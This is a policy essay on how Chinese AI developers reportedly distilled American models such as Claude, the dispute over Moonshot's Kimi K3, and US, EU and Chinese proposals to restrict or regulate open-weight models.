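Stanford's Alpaca showed in 2023 how cheap copying through paid access could be. The researchers took 175 human-written tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and had an OpenAI model expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these cost less than another $100. In a blind comparison, team members preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

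Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that this near-tie was misleading. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the imitations hardly improved on their starting models in tests of skills that the collected answers didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. Imitation did work on narrow tasks when the researchers had collected plenty of relevant answers, and a stronger starting model helped more than extra data.

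Both exceptions largely apply today, because Chinese companies start from strong models of their own and collect answers on chosen skills. They can also copy the steps that many newer models write out when working through a problem, and a student model can learn from those too. DeepSeek measured the benefit within its own family of models in its R1 paper (2025). On problems from a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's worked solutions scored 72.6 per cent, while the same base model scored 47 per cent after long reinforcement learning without those solutions.

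Even a few thousand good examples may be worth collecting. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. They cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

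### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

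Each request looked harmless on its own, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one valuable skill. It traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

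DeepSeek went beyond imitation by having Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's answers tends to remain weaker than that model, but there is no such obvious limit when it is trained on its own answers and the stronger model only grades them.

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected about 6.8 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. Even at $50 per million tokens, the output price that Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives for Anthropic's later model Fable, they would have cost $340,000. Distilled text on this scale is cheap, but it can't replace the bulk of training. It can make a difference at the end, once a model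 has acquired broad knowledge and the developer is training it to carry out tasks.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and favours the chip restrictions that it says distillation undermines. The US government has since made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had targeted. Z.ai, for example, had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They wrote that the campaigns had gone ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing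 of directing them.

The agencies advised American companies to improve detection, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A better reply is that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said that "legitimate" distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The US government's objection is to covert copying on a large scale. OpenAI and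 Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so distillers may be breaking a contract, and using fake accounts strengthens the case against them. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters.

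Whether or not it is legal, distillation spreads capabilities to people the developer would not serve. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems.

### Where did Kimi K3's abilities come from?

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers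 Reporter's Question*.

Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but most of the capabilities of a model of K3's size must have come from earlier training. Moonshot may also have trained K3 on answers from older Claude models, which were the subject of Anthropic's February accusation.

K3's weakness at hacking may be a sign that it was distilled from Claude. The Decoder reasons that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of the skill and be worse at it. That would fit K3's results, which are strong in general but much weaker on exploits. But Moonshot may simply not have trained K3 much on hacking. Three months later, by Moonshot's own account, its further training had made K3.1 Pro far better at hacking than K3. Kratsios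 also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that US rules bar it from buying. If so, some of K3's progress came from computing power, and distillation explains less of it.

Insiders also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models in general. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Shutting distillers out could lengthen American companies' lead considerably if the official is right, but would help them much less if the other two are.

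Account records show what a company collected, but not how much its model improved as a result. The direct test would be to train the same base model with and without the collected answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers, but only Moonshot could run that test for K3. Outsiders can look for traces of copying. A closed model's developer can make it choose words in a faint statistical pattern, and researchers showed in 2024 that a model trained on such text picks up a detectable trace of the pattern. Finding that trace would prove copying, but wouldn't measure how much the copying helped. A model that introduces itself as Claude is weaker evidence, because it could have learned to do so from the chatbot text that now fills the web.

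How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier may eventually provide better evidence of how much the Chinese strategy depends on distillation. Kratsios argued in April that distilled models might not keep up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, Axios reported. If distillation is the core of the strategy, open-weight models should fall further behind once those defences work. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking had instead shrunk to 4 to 7 months by July, but the defences may not have worked yet. If progress in open-weight models does slow later, a shortage of chips could just as well be the cause.

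## Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Before Kimi K3, US administrations of both parties had chosen not to restrict the publication of model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government watch open-weight models for signs of danger and be ready to act if it found any. The Biden administration did write an export rule for weights in January 2025, but it covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the decision to publish with the developer.

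### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Within days of K3's release, parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans for a de facto ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials had worked on several such plans in 2025, but colleagues who wanted light regulation had blocked them all. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and prominent supporter of light regulation, had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser, still opposed a ban and wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, Axios reported.

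| Option | What it would do | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to export American technology to the listed company | Z.ai listed since January 2025; no new listing of a model developer over K3 or distillation |
| Treasury sanctions | Bar Americans from dealing with the company | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Liability for hosts | Let American firms host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and pay for breaches | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
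| Supply-chain rules | Use the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology against Chinese models | Drafted in 2025, not adopted |
| Security advisory | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | Agencies issued one in September, but about distillation |
| Procurement ban | Keep Chinese models out of government systems | Bills pending in Congress |
| Disclosure | Make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use | Under discussion |

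The Entity List controls exports to a named company but doesn't forbid anyone to download models the company has published. Axios' sources nevertheless expected a designation to cut off American access to a developer's models. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 afterward. A listing can deter American customers and make chips harder to buy, but these effects are much weaker than those of a ban.

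Sanctions would go further, but the emergency-powers law behind most of them exempts imports of "informational materials". Two federal judges blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. It is unclear whether model weights would count as informational materials.

Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had also held off to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for the list by June. In July the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had access to advanced American chips, and talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are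 Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. But officials had taken no punitive action as of 20 November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The disclosure plan described in that report was a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing.

Procurement bans have advanced further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, which would apply to the Defense Department, names ten developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. It also covers any model substantially derived from theirs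 through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

That last provision would be hard to apply. Composer 2 is clearly a derivative, because the coding company Anysphere built it on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen for its own use, and at some point retraining leaves little of the original. Kimi supplied only early training data for Thinking Machines' Inkling, but the provision lists distillation, so someone would have to decide how much of another model's output a developer can train on before the new model counts as a derivative. The government would also have to remove models from its own systems. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

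A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei network equipment. That equipment spread through rural America because it was cheap, and Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing it. The report makes 12 recommendations, listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building an American open-weight alternative. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

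These proposals mainly address dependence on Chinese technology and flaws or hidden behaviour in the models. Those concerns are reasonable, but they are different from proliferation. Rules for federal contractors and requirements to post disclosures on websites would not stop a criminal from using a private copy of K3.

The liability plan comes closest to affecting misuse, because few people can run K3 without a host, but it could backfire. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keeps its data separate. If liability drove those providers out of the business, their customers could move to hosts abroad, where American authorities would find it harder to have users monitored or banned.

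### Arguments against restriction

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the case for restricting open models depends on their marginal risk. They proposed that analysts first establish what attackers can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools, and how well existing defences work, then ask what an open model adds and whether defences can adapt. Using this method, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also found that most existing studies of misuse skipped some of these steps.

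The method still seems right, but the judgement about hacking is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own. The House chairmen also point to South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence of real harm, but it doesn't establish the marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools. If the tool accessed the model through DeepSeek's service, publishing the weights may have made no difference.

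A rule based on marginal risk could let the total danger keep growing. Each developer would compare its model only with what people can already download, so every release may add only a little risk. For example, releasing K3.1 Pro looks almost harmless when the model is compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, although both far outscored K3 at hacking. A regulator could instead compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, or with a fixed level of capability, but this would sometimes forbid a release that changes little.

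*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard's reply to Anderljung and colleagues, argued that licensing AI development would concentrate power in the few companies and governments with full access to the models, leaving everyone else with only the limited access those few allowed. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, preferred regulating harmful uses.

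Restricting closed American models may increase demand for open Chinese ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality in real time and abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Nobody can cut off a company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model such as K3. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, Axios reported in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

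But open weights spread power unevenly. Only well-funded organisations can run K3 themselves, and the largest developers still keep their best models private. Regulating uses, as Howard prefers, also works best when the authorities can identify the user, which is harder when the user runs a private copy.

Defenders would also lose a useful tool if open-weight models disappeared. The best-known example of such use is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during its breach in July 2026. A closed model's filter can have trouble distinguishing a defender who is analysing an attack from the attacker. Developers can give vetted defenders a less restricted version, but the vetting has to happen before the emergency. Small organisations are the least likely to have been vetted, so this argument for keeping open-weight models is stronger for them than for large banks or software companies.

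The most practical objection to a national ban is that foreign copies would remain available. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights would make an outright US ban nearly impossible. Law-abiding companies would comply, but criminals would keep their copies or download new ones from another country. A ban might still reduce a developer's income and lead it to release fewer models. That effect would be slow, and American users who run the weights themselves may already pay the developer nothing.

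### Whose interests restriction serves

Axios reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI have long favoured safety rules that in some cases include licensing. One of its sources said that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The source was anonymous and, in Axios' account, named no laboratory, so this is weak evidence against any one company.

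In October, Anthropic made a narrower request. It asked other American model providers and cloud companies to adopt defences against distillation like its own, because distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Neither measure would stop an American company from publishing weights, but both would slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic would benefit from that even if its safety warnings are correct.

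Supporters of open models have interests as well. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells the chips people run them on, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer. Motives on both sides are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

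### Where controls still work

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they target the right chokepoints. The chips used to train the next model are an obvious candidate. A data centre is much harder to copy than a file, and a developer that can't get enough computing power to train a model can't release it. Restricting chips would not affect K3, but it could delay its successors.

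The US government tightened this control in November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported a new Commerce Department rule, part of a wider clampdown on how Chinese developers build their models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), the restrictions cover some advanced computing outside China, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. A delay to one model could have other causes, and it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

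Controlling access to closed models is another way to limit copying. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that Sacks took such defences as a reason for the government to intervene less, but Anthropic's defences protect only its own models.

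Once a model's weights are published, controls would have to apply to the hosts that run it for customers. A government could require hosts to verify who their customers are, monitor for hacking and cut off offenders. These rules would cover people who rent access to K3, but not groups that run it on their own chips or use a host in a country without such rules. They also seem less drastic than making hosts pay for every breach, and they would let defenders keep using the model.

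### Testing, staged release and time for defence

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes conditioning market access for every model, Chinese or American, on safety tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Equal treatment would partly answer the complaint that restrictions protect closed developers. The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 instead lets companies submit closed models for government review and does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

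*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a legal safe harbour that would exempt AI companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed independent risk tests. This would give customers an American alternative to Qwen and Kimi, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. The schedule would also put pressure on the testers, who would have to be free to fail a model that customers were already expecting. They would also need to test versions of each model with the refusals removed.

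Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems before everyone has the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The developer can stop at any stage before it releases the full model's weights, but it cannot undo that release.

Anthropic began giving selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which stopped at the first stage. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. If GLM-5.3 ended the defenders' head start in September, as Anthropic believed, that head start lasted about five months.

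The partners' count of more than 10,000 flaws overstates the protection, because each flaw still needs a patch and every user has to install it. Hospitals and small companies often take months to do so. No one can know how many of these flaws attackers would have found. Still, Glasswing is the clearest case of defenders using the lag as Pilz and colleagues had hoped. It didn't require a ban on open models or China's agreement, but someone had to choose who got the model first. Anthropic made that choice in April, but by July the government had begun dictating access to the newest American models, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That week the White House also launched a clearinghouse with private companies for software vulnerabilities.

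### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for more capable open-weight models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence are exempt from some duties, such as supplying technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model must.

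K3 probably meets the threshold. It has 104 billion parameters active per token, so at the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter for each training token, it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, close to what Meta used for the largest Llama 3. Many newer Chinese models might not qualify for the open-source relief anyway. The House chairmen found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the European Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence with such conditions as free and open.

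These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would remove the official download but not the copies people had already downloaded, so the law is most effective before publication, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company with little business in Europe could also be difficult. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced any action against the developer of an open-weight model.

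### China

China's government is better placed than Washington or Brussels to prevent the next release, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped all three. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". He also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the call for openness as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

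China benefits from openness because companies around the world build on its models, and its startups that can't get enough chips to serve many customers can let others host their models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to abandon openness, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and a strong model can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. If he is right, the growing hacking ability of open-weight models may do more than American pressure to change China's policy.

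Uren wrote in July that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. No such restriction appears to have taken effect by December 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.
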